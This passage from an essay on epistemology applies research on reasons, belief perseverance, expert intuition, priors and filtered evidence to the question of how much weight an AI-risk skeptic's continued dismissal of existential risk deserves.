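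Philosophers do not agree on what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. Causal theories require the reason to cause the belief in an appropriate way. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes several alternatives. On one, basing depends on whether the reason seems good to the person. On another, it depends on what she would say if asked to defend the belief. On a dispositional account, it depends on whether she would revise or give up the belief if she lost the reason.

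These accounts can give different verdicts on the same critic. If basing is a matter of what people say in their own defense, she based her dismissal on the forecast of centuries, because that is what she said. On the dispositional account she did not, unless losing the forecast has made her less sure. The dispositional account is the useful one here, and a reason that passes its test is an operative reason: without it, the belief would weaken. (The word "weaken" is important. If she had two grounds and either was enough, she would keep her belief after losing one of them, and a test that only asked whether she gave it up would wrongly conclude that neither ground had supported it.)

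The philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed the standard counterexample to causal theories in 1971. A superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent only because tarot cards told him so. He also has evidence of the client's innocence that he recognizes as conclusive, but it plays no part in causing his belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer nonetheless knows his client is innocent. *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* (2019) reports that the case has divided epistemologists ever since. Some accept that the lawyer bases his belief on the evidence and expect any theory of basing to accommodate this. Others deny that he does, or deny that he has knowledge. Still others doubt that anyone could recognize evidence as conclusive and remain entirely unmoved by it.

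An observer doesn't have to take a side, because he can judge the lawyer's file separately from the lawyer's belief that the client is innocent. The file proves the client's innocence regardless of the cards. The lawyer would have been equally convinced if the cards had favored a guilty man, so that belief isn't evidence. Likewise, if our critic now produces a good second argument, the observer should accept it on its merits, whether she had it in 2015 or thought of it last week. He needs to consider that history only while he has to rely on her word.

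A belief can also have a reliable cause that the believer doesn't know about. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes bar patrons who never notice the subliminal messages that lead them to believe the bar sells hot pretzels. If a patron reliably responds to such messages, he plausibly knows about the pretzels, even though he couldn't give a reason. So a critic who can't explain her belief can still be right for a good reason.

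### People who run out of reasons in an interview

Psychologists have tested what happens when someone answers every reason a person gives for a verdict. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister on vacation, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterward. An interviewer played devil's advocate against anyone who condemned them, answering concerns about birth defects by pointing to the contraception and concerns about emotional damage by pointing out that there had been none.

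At the start, 20 percent of the students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. The other 68 percent still condemned it, and many said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt concluded that the judgment comes from a flash of revulsion and that people look for the reasons afterward.

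In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had never accepted the interviewer's answers. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The undergraduates found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (average 83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

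Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none of those who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict. The average number of reasons each student was willing to choose from a list fell from two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. By the standard of the original study, they were dumbfounded. But when the experimenter asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. He pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 admitted that they'd had no good cause to drop their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to, or had thought the rules required them to assume no harm.

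In a third study, 53 students judged the story in one survey and reported their beliefs about harm in another, four weeks later. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and held that harmless acts are not wrong, so only they had no reason to condemn it. Four of the 14 had condemned it anyway. In interviews, one said he had only been reporting the social norm, and two noticed the conflict and each changed one of their answers. The fourth kept his verdict but couldn't defend it. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

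That figure makes the effect look rarer than it may be, because most of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded. Only 14 could have, and one did, but a sample that small can't distinguish a rare effect from a fairly common one. Royzman and colleagues also concede that some students may have inferred the harm from their feeling that the act was wrong. If so, those students had reasons, but they derived them from the verdict. Similarly, a critic who is certain that the risk is negligible can infer that every argument for it must contain a mistake somewhere, and sincerely report that she has grounds.

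The later evidence is mixed. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), notes that direct support for the effect had been limited to the single study from 2000. Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. *Moral Dumbfounding*, an online guide to this research, cites further evidence for this finding from McHugh and colleagues in 2023. Haidt's side can take the finding as a sign that verdicts don't depend on reasons, but it could also mean that people have reasons and find them harder to retrieve when they are busy.

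In either case, an observer should not conclude much from a critic's failure to give reasons on stage or in a live interview. A journalist who tells a critic to assume that human-level AI is fifteen years away, and then asks why it isn't dangerous, puts her in the same position as Royzman's students. She may have reasons but manage only "I just don't find it plausible." The students, however, could state their reasons once the pressure was off. A critic who has had ten years, a reputation and a choice of editors has less of an excuse, unless her reasons are of a kind that can't be put into words.

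### When an intuition deserves trust

A person can have good grounds for a judgment without being able to state them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses couldn't say at first. The researchers then took them through specific incidents and found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

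Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when to trust a judgment of this kind. They had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good snap decisions, while Daniel Kahneman had studied professionals whose confidence was not justified. Kahneman had first seen such confidence in himself as a young officer in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

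Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, whether or not the expert can name them, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A nurse judging whether an infant is sick can meet both conditions, because sick infants show early signs and she learns within days whether she was right. Stock prices are not regular enough, since traders would already have acted on any reliable public sign. Long-term political forecasting has the same problem, and experienced experts have done no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. They say both kinds of forecast are made in a "zero-validity" environment.

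The expert's confidence is not one of the conditions. People cannot tell a skilled intuition from a guess by how it feels, and their confidence depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is.

Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A professional who is right every day about one thing may well feel equally sure about a related one, and neither she nor the people watching her can easily tell where her skill ends.

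AI existential risk is not one judgment, so it has to face the two conditions piece by piece. The table gives a rough assessment.

| What the critic is judging | Are there regular cues? | How soon does she learn whether she was right? | Weight for an unstated intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a new design will train successfully | Yes | Days to months | High |
| How far current methods will get in two years | Some | Two years, a few times in a career | Moderate |
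| When human-level AI will arrive | Few | Once, perhaps decades later | Low |
| How a system more capable than people would behave | Uncertain, as weaker systems are only a partial guide | Not before such a system exists | Low |
| Whether society would contain a serious failure | Almost none | Not before the failure | Close to none |

A researcher who has trained hundreds of systems may have a well-founded sense that a certain method is about to stall, and an observer should take that sense seriously even if she can't explain it. But her experience is in building systems, and it gives her no practice in judging how institutions would behave, such as whether governments would notice a failing system in time or whether people would hand it control of a power grid because a competitor had done so. In Carlsmith's argument, her experience bears most on the premises about timelines and the difficulty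 of alignment, and least on whether failures would end in the disempowerment of humanity.

The critic also gets no useful feedback on the risk as a whole. She has correctly predicted each year that AI would not destroy humanity, but people who expect a catastrophe in 2040 would have made the same predictions. The same limits apply to her opponents, so a researcher's unexplained dread about superintelligence deserves as little weight as a colleague's unexplained calm.

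Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are an intermediate case. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012 that AI experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This finding became well known, but AI Impacts traced it to errors in constructing and reading a spreadsheet (*Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*), and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Experts may still predict AI badly, but the finding is no longer a reason to think they predict it no better than anyone else, so the low weight in the table has to be justified by the slow feedback.

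### Many critics with one ground

How much more a whole department's intuition should count than one critic's depends on where its members got it. Suppose ten critics dismiss the risk, and each dismissal alone has the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example. If they judged independently, the ten together would multiply the odds against a serious risk by about 58. An observer who started with a 50 percent probability of serious risk would end below 2 percent.

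Now suppose that all ten trained in the same few laboratories and absorbed the same outlook (what Yudkowsky calls a profession's zeitgeist), and that each dismisses the risk whenever the outlook does. Their ten dismissals are then no more evidence than one. If the outlook's verdict has the same ratio of 1.5, the observer should stop at 40 percent. Real critics fall somewhere in between. If each also does a little checking of her own, which contributes a factor of 1.05, the ten together have a ratio of about 2.4 and bring the observer to 29 percent. Ten critics are then stronger evidence than one, but much less than ten times as strong.

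The critic's colleagues still deserve some weight, about as much as one witness. Yudkowsky allows that a profession may have good reason for its outlook, and their shared ground could be good if it is something like decades of failed predictions of machine intelligence. But their agreement can't make the ground good, and it probably makes each of them surer than the ground warrants. Kahneman and Klein warn that when evidence is both redundant and flimsy, people hold their judgments too confidently and state them too assertively.

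Agreement among critics is stronger evidence when they have different backgrounds. If a roboticist, an economist and a historian of technology all dismiss the risk, and each draws on cases the others have never worked with, the observer has closer to three independent pieces of evidence than one. The same test applies to people who are worried. If a hundred researchers took their fear from the same two books, their agreement counts as about one piece of evidence, plus whatever each of them checked.

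### Opposing the use of the claim

Some of the reasons critics leave unstated, or state only to other audiences, don't support the view that the risk is small. For example, a critic may fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Critics with this concern argue that if large AI companies persuade legislators that AI could end humanity, those companies will be able to afford the resulting licenses and audits, but the expense will ruin university laboratories and small competitors. LeCun has made this charge publicly.

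A doctor can oppose a compulsory quarantine because the police will abuse it and poor families will lose their income. Those may be excellent reasons, but they have no bearing on how deadly the disease is. Fear of regulatory capture is likewise a reason to reject certain laws. If the critic meant that action now is unwarranted, this fear is relevant to the part of her claim about those laws, and someone should examine it with evidence about who would gain and who would lose from them. It does not support the claim that the risk itself is negligible.

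An unstated political motive can explain why a critic keeps dismissing AI risk. Publicly conceding that the risk might be real would help a bill she wants to defeat, so she keeps calling the risk negligible. The more seriously legislators take AI, the more a concession would hurt her cause, and her dismissals could become more emphatic even as her own estimate of the risk rises. An observer who finds that a dismissal has this motive should give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

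People sometimes answer a different question than the one they were asked, like the student who reported the social norm instead of his own verdict on the siblings. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people asked to justify their verdict on a harmless but offensive act were more often at a loss than people asked to justify their verdict on the character of the person who committed it. By analogy, a critic who struggles to say why the risk is small, but speaks fluently about the vanity and commercial interests of the people who warn of it, may have well-supported views about those people but not about the risk.

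The charge of capture justifies only one kind of change to an observer's estimate of AI risk. Suppose he raised his estimate because company executives said their products could be dangerous, and he then learns that they stand to profit from saying so. He now has a reason to disregard their testimony but no evidence that it is false, so he should return to his earlier estimate and go no lower.

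## A prior held before any argument

Perhaps our critic had no other argument in 2015. The idea that machines might end humanity struck her as very unlikely the first time she heard it, and when a journalist asked her why, she said "human-level AI is centuries off."

The worked example gave a critic of this kind a 95 percent chance of persisting whether or not the risk is serious, so her persistence is no evidence either way. This is too harsh on some critics, because some priors have better sources than others. A prior is defensible if its holder can point to facts that would lead a newcomer to start in about the same place, such as how often past predictions of doom have failed or how slowly the world usually changes. It is irrelevant if it comes from something that has no bearing on AI, such as a calm temperament, pride in a profession or a financial interest. A critic's prior may come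 from both kinds of source, since a calm person may also give reassuring statistics too much weight.

### A low estimate that moves and stays low

Suppose she put the risk at 0.1 percent in 2015, and "centuries off" had cut her odds to a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. When that reason fails, she has to undo the cut:

1/999 × 5 = 5/999, or about 0.5 percent

Her estimate is now five times what it was, but she can still consistently call the risk small. In 2015, she would have put the odds against catastrophe at about 200 to 1 even without the argument.

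The same loss matters much more to someone who started higher.

| Estimate while the reason stood | After losing it | After losing another of the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 5% | 21% | 57% |

Someone whose prior for AI risk was 5 percent can't keep dismissing it as before after losing a reason this strong. A critic who cites a low prior to defend her continued dismissal therefore has to say how low it was.

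Whether 0.5 percent is negligible is a separate question. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.5 percent chance of extinction means 40 million expected deaths, up from 8 million at 0.1 percent. She might reply that she ignores any speculative risk below 1 percent. That policy is consistent, but she would have to stop ignoring AI risk if another reason of the same strength failed, because her estimate would then be 2.4 percent.

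She would be wrong not to change her estimate at all. If it was 0.1 percent before the reason failed and is still 0.1 percent afterward, and nothing else has changed, then either the reason never contributed to her estimate or she hasn't accounted for its failure. Claiming afterward that her earlier estimate was lower becomes harder to defend as more reasons fail. If she says 0.1 percent today, after losing three reasons that each cut her odds fivefold, her estimate must have been about 1 in 125,000 when she still had all three. If she also said 0.1 percent then, she has ignored a factor of 125.

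Observers rarely catch this mistake because critics rarely give numbers. "Negligible" can describe both 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent, so a critic who updated correctly can sound the same as one who ignored the news.

### Counting failed predictions of doom

Suppose the critic explains her 0.5 percent by saying that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The observer can check this figure with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has failed to happen on n occasions, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). With 200 failed predictions of doom, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

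The result depends on which predictions belong in the count. Most of the 200 might come from prophets who cited scripture or comets. If the observer thinks that only ten resemble a warning from engineers about a technology they are building themselves, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8 percent. The two of them can now discuss their crux, which is whether AI risk belongs with the prophecies or with the engineers' warnings.

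A list of failed extinction predictions is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The critic can partly fix this by counting predictions of lesser disasters that people do survive, such as famines, financial crashes and epidemics. But some of those predictions came true, so including them would raise her base rate.

Many skeptical forecasters share a prior that change is usually slow. The critic abandoned her forecast of "centuries" because AI progressed much faster than she had expected. That progress also weakens this prior, because it is evidence that AI is an exception to the usual pace. She can still point out that institutions and industries change slowly even when AI research moves quickly.

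A single sentence in a longer argument can also hide a base rate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises. One premise extracted from LeCun is that every technological breakthrough in history has met with countermeasures, in a continuing back-and-forth. This is a claim about a track record, so an observer can look up how long the countermeasures took and how much damage came first, and can ask whether the record applies to AI. In his own interview, Yampolskiy said that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but that existential risks allow no second chance. If he is right, a history of recoverable failures is weak evidence about existential risk.

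LeCun stated this premise outright. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 percent of the 1,943 conclusions in their collection depended on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. The language models had to infer the missing premises, so the figure's accuracy depends on the accuracy of their inferences. Still, it suggests that an observer will often have to ask a critic for her base rate.

### Beliefs that outlive invented evidence

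A critic may keep her view even after she sees that her reason for it no longer holds. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, and have produced it in the laboratory by giving people evidence and then telling them it was made up.

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters then told them they had done well or badly, but had chosen these results at random. Even after the experimenters explained this, participants who had been told they succeeded thought they were better at the task than those who had been told they failed. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the session and overheard the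 explanation made the same mistake about the participants' abilities. The experimenters could generally correct participants' views of themselves by also explaining how perseverance works.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether a general theory would survive in the same way. They gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to a questionnaire about taking risks. Half the students read that the successful firefighter was the bolder of the two, and the rest read the reverse. In the first experiment, with 70 students, everyone who read the cases wrote an explanation of the pattern. Most of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the pattern and did not know the true relationship. Their theories did not weaken by a statistically significant amount.

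The second experiment, with 60 students, tested the effect of writing an explanation. One group only read the cases. Another read them and then learned that they were fictitious. The third read them, wrote an explanation, and then learned that they were fictitious. All three groups then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. The numbers below are the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

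| Group | Read that bold men succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, no explanation written | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

The gap should have closed once the students learned that the cases were fictitious. Among those who had written nothing, it was still 45 percent as large as in the group that was never told, and among those who had written an explanation, it was 84 percent as large. The second figure may overstate how much of the gap survived, because writing may have strengthened those students' beliefs before they learned the truth, and Anderson and colleagues had no group that wrote an explanation and was never told.

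The second experiment had only ten students in each cell. Anderson and colleagues cite similar results for beliefs about one's own persuasiveness and logical reasoning, but overlapping teams produced those results, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be.

Some of this perseverance may be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even bad data can draw a person's attention to a real mechanism, or remind him of good evidence he had overlooked. A student who reads about the bold firefighter may realize that hesitation costs lives, which is true even though the case was invented. A Bayesian would still count whatever support that thought provides.

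But students who read the opposite case thought of impulsive men who run into danger, and they found that explanation just as satisfying. One student who had read that bold men succeed told the experimenters that the study would fail because nobody could be convinced of the reverse. A student who knows he would have found a good story for either pattern should give his story a likelihood ratio close to 1. If he had a 95 percent chance of thinking of a good story when the pattern is real and a 90 percent chance when it is not, the ratio is 1.06.

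Our critic has spent ten years explaining why human-level AI is centuries off. She may have told audiences that machines lack common sense and that every earlier boom in AI ended in disappointment. These explanations still make her conclusion feel likely after the forecast has failed. If she first thought of them while defending the forecast, she should ask whether she would have found equally satisfying explanations for the opposite view. The same applies to someone who has spent ten years explaining how a superintelligence would escape.

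### How experts explain a failed forecast

The firefighter theories were minutes old and nobody's reputation depended on them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and checked their forecasts against events.

In part of the study, Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of a situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was. The answers determine how far an expert should move afterward. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of her view, and says that a government has a 90 percent chance of surviving if she is right and a 30 percent chance if her rival is. If the government falls, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and her confidence should drop from 80 to 36 percent. Tetlock found that experts were more willing to raise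 their confidence after a success than to lower it after a failure. Those whose predictions failed often kept most of their original confidence and explained why the failure didn't count.

He lists seven of these explanations, which he calls belief system defenses. The table paraphrases them and adds an invented version of each for our critic.

| Defense | What a critic of AI risk might say |
|---|---|
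| The conditions for the forecast never held | "I was talking about the methods of 2015, and the field switched to others." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have known that investors would pay for so many chips." |
| It almost happened | "Progress would have stalled without one lucky discovery." |
| The timing was off | "The field will still hit a wall, only later." |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast technology, so my miss means little." |
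| It was the right mistake | "Underrating AI did less harm than a panic would have." |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I always gave it a 10 percent chance." |

Any of these explanations can be true. A forecast about the methods of 2015 has little bearing on other methods, and events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. The explanations are suspicious because people mostly use them after a forecast fails. An expert whose forecast comes true could also say that she was lucky, or that it nearly went the other way, but few do.

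Some of the defenses also weaken the critic's position more than she may notice. If nobody can forecast technology, she can't justify 0.1 percent either, since giving a number that low requires a lot of knowledge about where technology is going. "It was the right mistake" compares the harm done by different errors, which doesn't support the forecast. The 10 percent defense is reasonable once, but the chance of three independent misses of that kind is 1 in 1,000, and by then it is more likely that her probabilities were wrong.

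People who are worried about AI use the same defenses. Someone who predicted a catastrophe by 2025 can say that he was only wrong about the timing, but he should lower his confidence as much as he would ask the critic to lower hers.

### Learning where a belief came from

Suppose the critic realizes she dismissed the risk in 2015 mainly because everyone in her laboratory did. Philosophers disagree about whether a discovery like this should make her less confident.

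A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White says he believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief. The hard cases are those where the cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He concluded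 that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) reviews several replies to Cohen. Ronald Dworkin replies that a person with good reasons for a belief can keep it and count himself lucky that his upbringing steered him toward it. White replies that Cohen's discovery is troubling only because it shows that intelligent people disagree with him. On White's view, the critic learns nothing from the history of her belief that she didn't already know from the existence of worried experts.

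Vavova rejects both replies. She imagines someone who reads some data in an experiment and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell him that they used subliminal images to push half the participants toward a particular reading of the data, and that they can't say which half he was in. Dworkin's reply would let him answer that pet therapy does work, so he must have been in the other half. This is a bad answer because it uses the belief in question to defend that belief. His worry also doesn't depend on disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, learning about the brainwashing would still be a reason to doubt it.

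Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. How far to revise depends on the case. For example, if people are right 90 percent of the time when they read the pet therapy data normally, and half the time when the images influence them, the participant should be about 70 percent confident.

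Vavova contrasts this with a stricter rule, which requires us to revise our beliefs unless we have independent reason to think that we are *not* mistaken. White objects to such demands because they lead to skepticism about everything. None of us has independent proof that we aren't brains in vats, so we would have to doubt all our beliefs. Vavova's rule avoids this because it doesn't require revision just because error is possible.

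The rule gives different results for our critic depending on what else she knows. Suppose there was another laboratory across town, full of people who worried about AI. She chose hers because of the commute, and would have called the two equally good at judging the future of the field. Then she has independent reason to think that one of them taught its people a mistaken view and that it could be hers, so she should become less confident. Suppose instead she knows that the other laboratory hired only people who were already afraid of AI, while hers hired without considering people's views on the subject. Then she has a reason, independent of her own view of the risk, to trust her training more.

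Many real cases are less clear. Yarandi calls them gray cases in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. In these, a person learns something about the origin of her belief that should worry her and gives her reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving the belief up. A critic who finds that her whole profession tends to share her view is probably in this position. She can keep it, but she should read the best argument against it before her next interview.

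### Could she have had someone else's prior?

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson reaches a more demanding conclusion. He asks what a person should think about the process that produced her prior.

Imagine the critic before she had any opinions, when she did not yet know whether she would turn out calm or anxious. Hanson calls her probabilities in that position a pre-prior. He requires that her actual prior equal what she would get by starting from the pre-prior and learning which priors she and everyone else had received. He calls this condition pre-rationality. For any event E,

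pre-prior(E, given that I received prior P and others received theirs) = P(E)

Suppose the critic's prior for catastrophe is 0.1 percent and her colleague's is 20 percent, and they have the same information. She believes that they differ only in temperament, and that temperament comes from a genetic lottery with no connection to AI. On that view, catastrophe would have been just as likely if the lottery had swapped their priors, so her pre-prior must give it the same probability in both cases. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 0.1 percent in the actual case and 20 percent in the swapped one, so she has to give up either the gap between their priors or her explanation of it.

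To keep the gap, she would have to believe that she would have received a higher prior only if catastrophe really were more likely, and that her colleague's prior tracks the danger only to the extent that it varies with hers. In Hanson's example, two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can say that genes caused the disagreement, because the same rules of inheritance apply to both and no gene for optimism depends on the size of the universe.

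The argument works only if rationality requires pre-rationality, which is open to doubt. Every chain of justification has to start somewhere, and nobody has ever been without a prior, so it isn't obvious that someone must be able to justify her prior from a position of having none. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on the paper, calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right". Few people have tested it in print. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reports that the paper came out after eight rejections and had 17 citations twelve years later.

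Even if Hanson is right, his result implies that the critic and her colleague should have the same prior but doesn't specify which one. It gives an observer no reason to think that the worried colleague's number is closer to the truth.

Vavova's rule lets the critic keep her prior until she has reason to think it mistaken, while Hanson's stricter rule requires her to believe that the prior's source tracked the truth. The critic may reasonably prefer Vavova's rule, since she has to start from some prior. But an observer deciding whether to adopt her prior already has his own, and he has no reason to replace it unless hers comes from something connected to the risk.

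### What the observer should do with her prior

If the critic's low estimate comes from her temperament, her profession's self-image or her stock options, she is equally likely to dismiss the risk whether or not it is real. Her dismissal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an observer who put the risk at 10 percent before hearing from her should keep that estimate.

The observer needs evidence before he decides that the critic's prior is of this kind. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them, and considers how often this can help someone keep a rational belief when others disagree. As the title indicates, the method also applies to the person using it. If the observer got his 10 percent from friends who were all anxious about AI, his number is open to the same complaint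 as hers.

If the critic's prior is defensible, he can examine the evidence for it. When she cites the 200 failed predictions, he can go through them and decide how many are comparable. Suppose his own evidence about AI, apart from any base rate, multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. If he accepts all 200 cases, he starts at 0.5 percent and ends at about 5 percent. If he accepts only ten, he starts at 8 percent and ends at about 48 percent. Either way, he has weighed her facts himself, so her verdict gives him no further reason to update.

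## New evidence that supports the old conclusion

A town councillor votes against a new bridge because she thinks the river is too wide to span. Engineers prove her wrong, but a survey then finds that the rock under one bank is crumbling, and she votes against the bridge again. She is right to keep her conclusion, because the survey gave her a new reason for it.

Our critic may have done the same. A change of reasons is ordinary learning if it meets three conditions:

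1. The new facts were not available when she first dismissed the risk.
2. They bear on the conclusion she is defending.
3. They would have moved someone with no stake in the answer.

The survey meets all three conditions. The first would fail if the councillor had instead cited an old report on the rock that had been in the town library for years. She would either have known about the report from the start and never mentioned it, or have gone looking for it once she needed it. The rock could still be crumbling, but the report would not explain her first vote.

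The second condition matters because a dismissal of AI risk can mean that human-level AI is far off, that advanced AI would be safe, or that action now is unwarranted. A new fact may support one of these claims and have no bearing on the others.

An observer can check the third condition by asking what the critic would have said about the opposite result. If low use of AI by businesses supports her dismissal, high use would have counted against it. If she would have called high use a bubble, she isn't learning from the figures.

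Even when a new reason meets all three conditions, the critic may not be able to return to her old estimate. In the earlier example, losing the reason "centuries off" raised her estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. New evidence that halves the odds lowers it to about 0.25 percent. She gets back to 0.1 percent only if the new evidence is as strong as the reason she lost.

### A new objection to a new argument

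Sometimes the argument for the risk changes, and the critic needs a new answer. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a related case from the company's experience, describing how its staff went from writing code by hand to using agents that write whole files. It adds that if AI systems become able to build their successors entirely on their own, people may be more likely to lose control of them.

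A critic could not have measured recursive self-improvement in 2015. If she now uses measurements to argue against it, she is responding to what her opponents currently say. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers her such an answer by showing that even full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or another input, such as computing power, may run short.

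An objection that undercuts the new argument only returns an observer to the estimate he had before he heard the argument. It also doesn't make the forecast of centuries credible again, because that forecast failed for other reasons.

### How often a search succeeds

A person looking for support for a conclusion will usually find some. Suppose the critic's dismissal is false, and after losing her first reason she goes through ten independent considerations, such as energy supply, research costs and business use. Each has a 20 percent chance of seeming to support the dismissal anyway. The chance that none does is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so she will find at least one about 89 percent of the time.

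Suppose a critic searches ten independent considerations for one that supports her dismissal of AI risk. If the dismissal is true, and each consideration has a 40 percent chance of supporting it, she will find at least one 99 percent of the time. If the dismissal is false, and each has a 20 percent chance, she will still find one 89 percent of the time. Finding one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.89, or 1.11, which lowers an observer's probability that the dismissal is false from 50 percent to 47 percent. If she had picked one consideration at random and it had supported her, the ratio would have been 2.

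The observer learns much more if he knows how many of the ten supported her.

| Considerations that support the dismissal, out of ten | Likelihood ratio for the dismissal | Chance the risk is serious, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 3 | 1.07 | 48% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12% |

If only one of the ten facts a critic checks supports her dismissal, that is strong evidence against it, since about four should have if it were true. Interviews rarely reveal this, because a critic will mention the one fact that helped and leave out the nine that didn't. Real findings also overlap. For example, businesses being slow to change could explain both low use of AI and small gains from it, so those two findings should count for less than two independent ones.

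### Evidence that someone has selected

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to show how much selection matters. The coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

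| How the speaker chooses | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| He picked those three flips before tossing the coin | 89% |
| He names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| He names every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Bottom Line* contrasts two people who write about which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the boxes for signs and then writes down her conclusion, so different signs would have led her to a different conclusion. A clever arguer first writes the conclusion favoring whichever box's owner paid him more and then looks for signs that support it, so his conclusion is evidence only about who paid more.

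A listener can still learn from how good the arguer's case is. In the comments on the essay about filtered evidence, a reader called g suggests asking how strong a case this arguer would make if the evidence were evenly balanced. The listener should become more confident if the actual case is stronger than that, and less confident if it is weaker. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes a similar point with a statistical model, in which a weak argument for a claim, from someone who should be presenting her best, can reasonably move a listener away from it. If our critic has had ten years and a large audience, and her best new reason is one disappointing business survey, the observer may reasonably infer that she couldn't find anything better.

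People can abuse this reasoning by dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered, and Yudkowsky warns against this in his essay. A listener who already knows the best arguments for his own side has no reason to suppose the speaker is hiding others, so the unwelcome fact should still count. An observer who has read widely about the dangers of AI is in this position when a skeptic shows him a new study.

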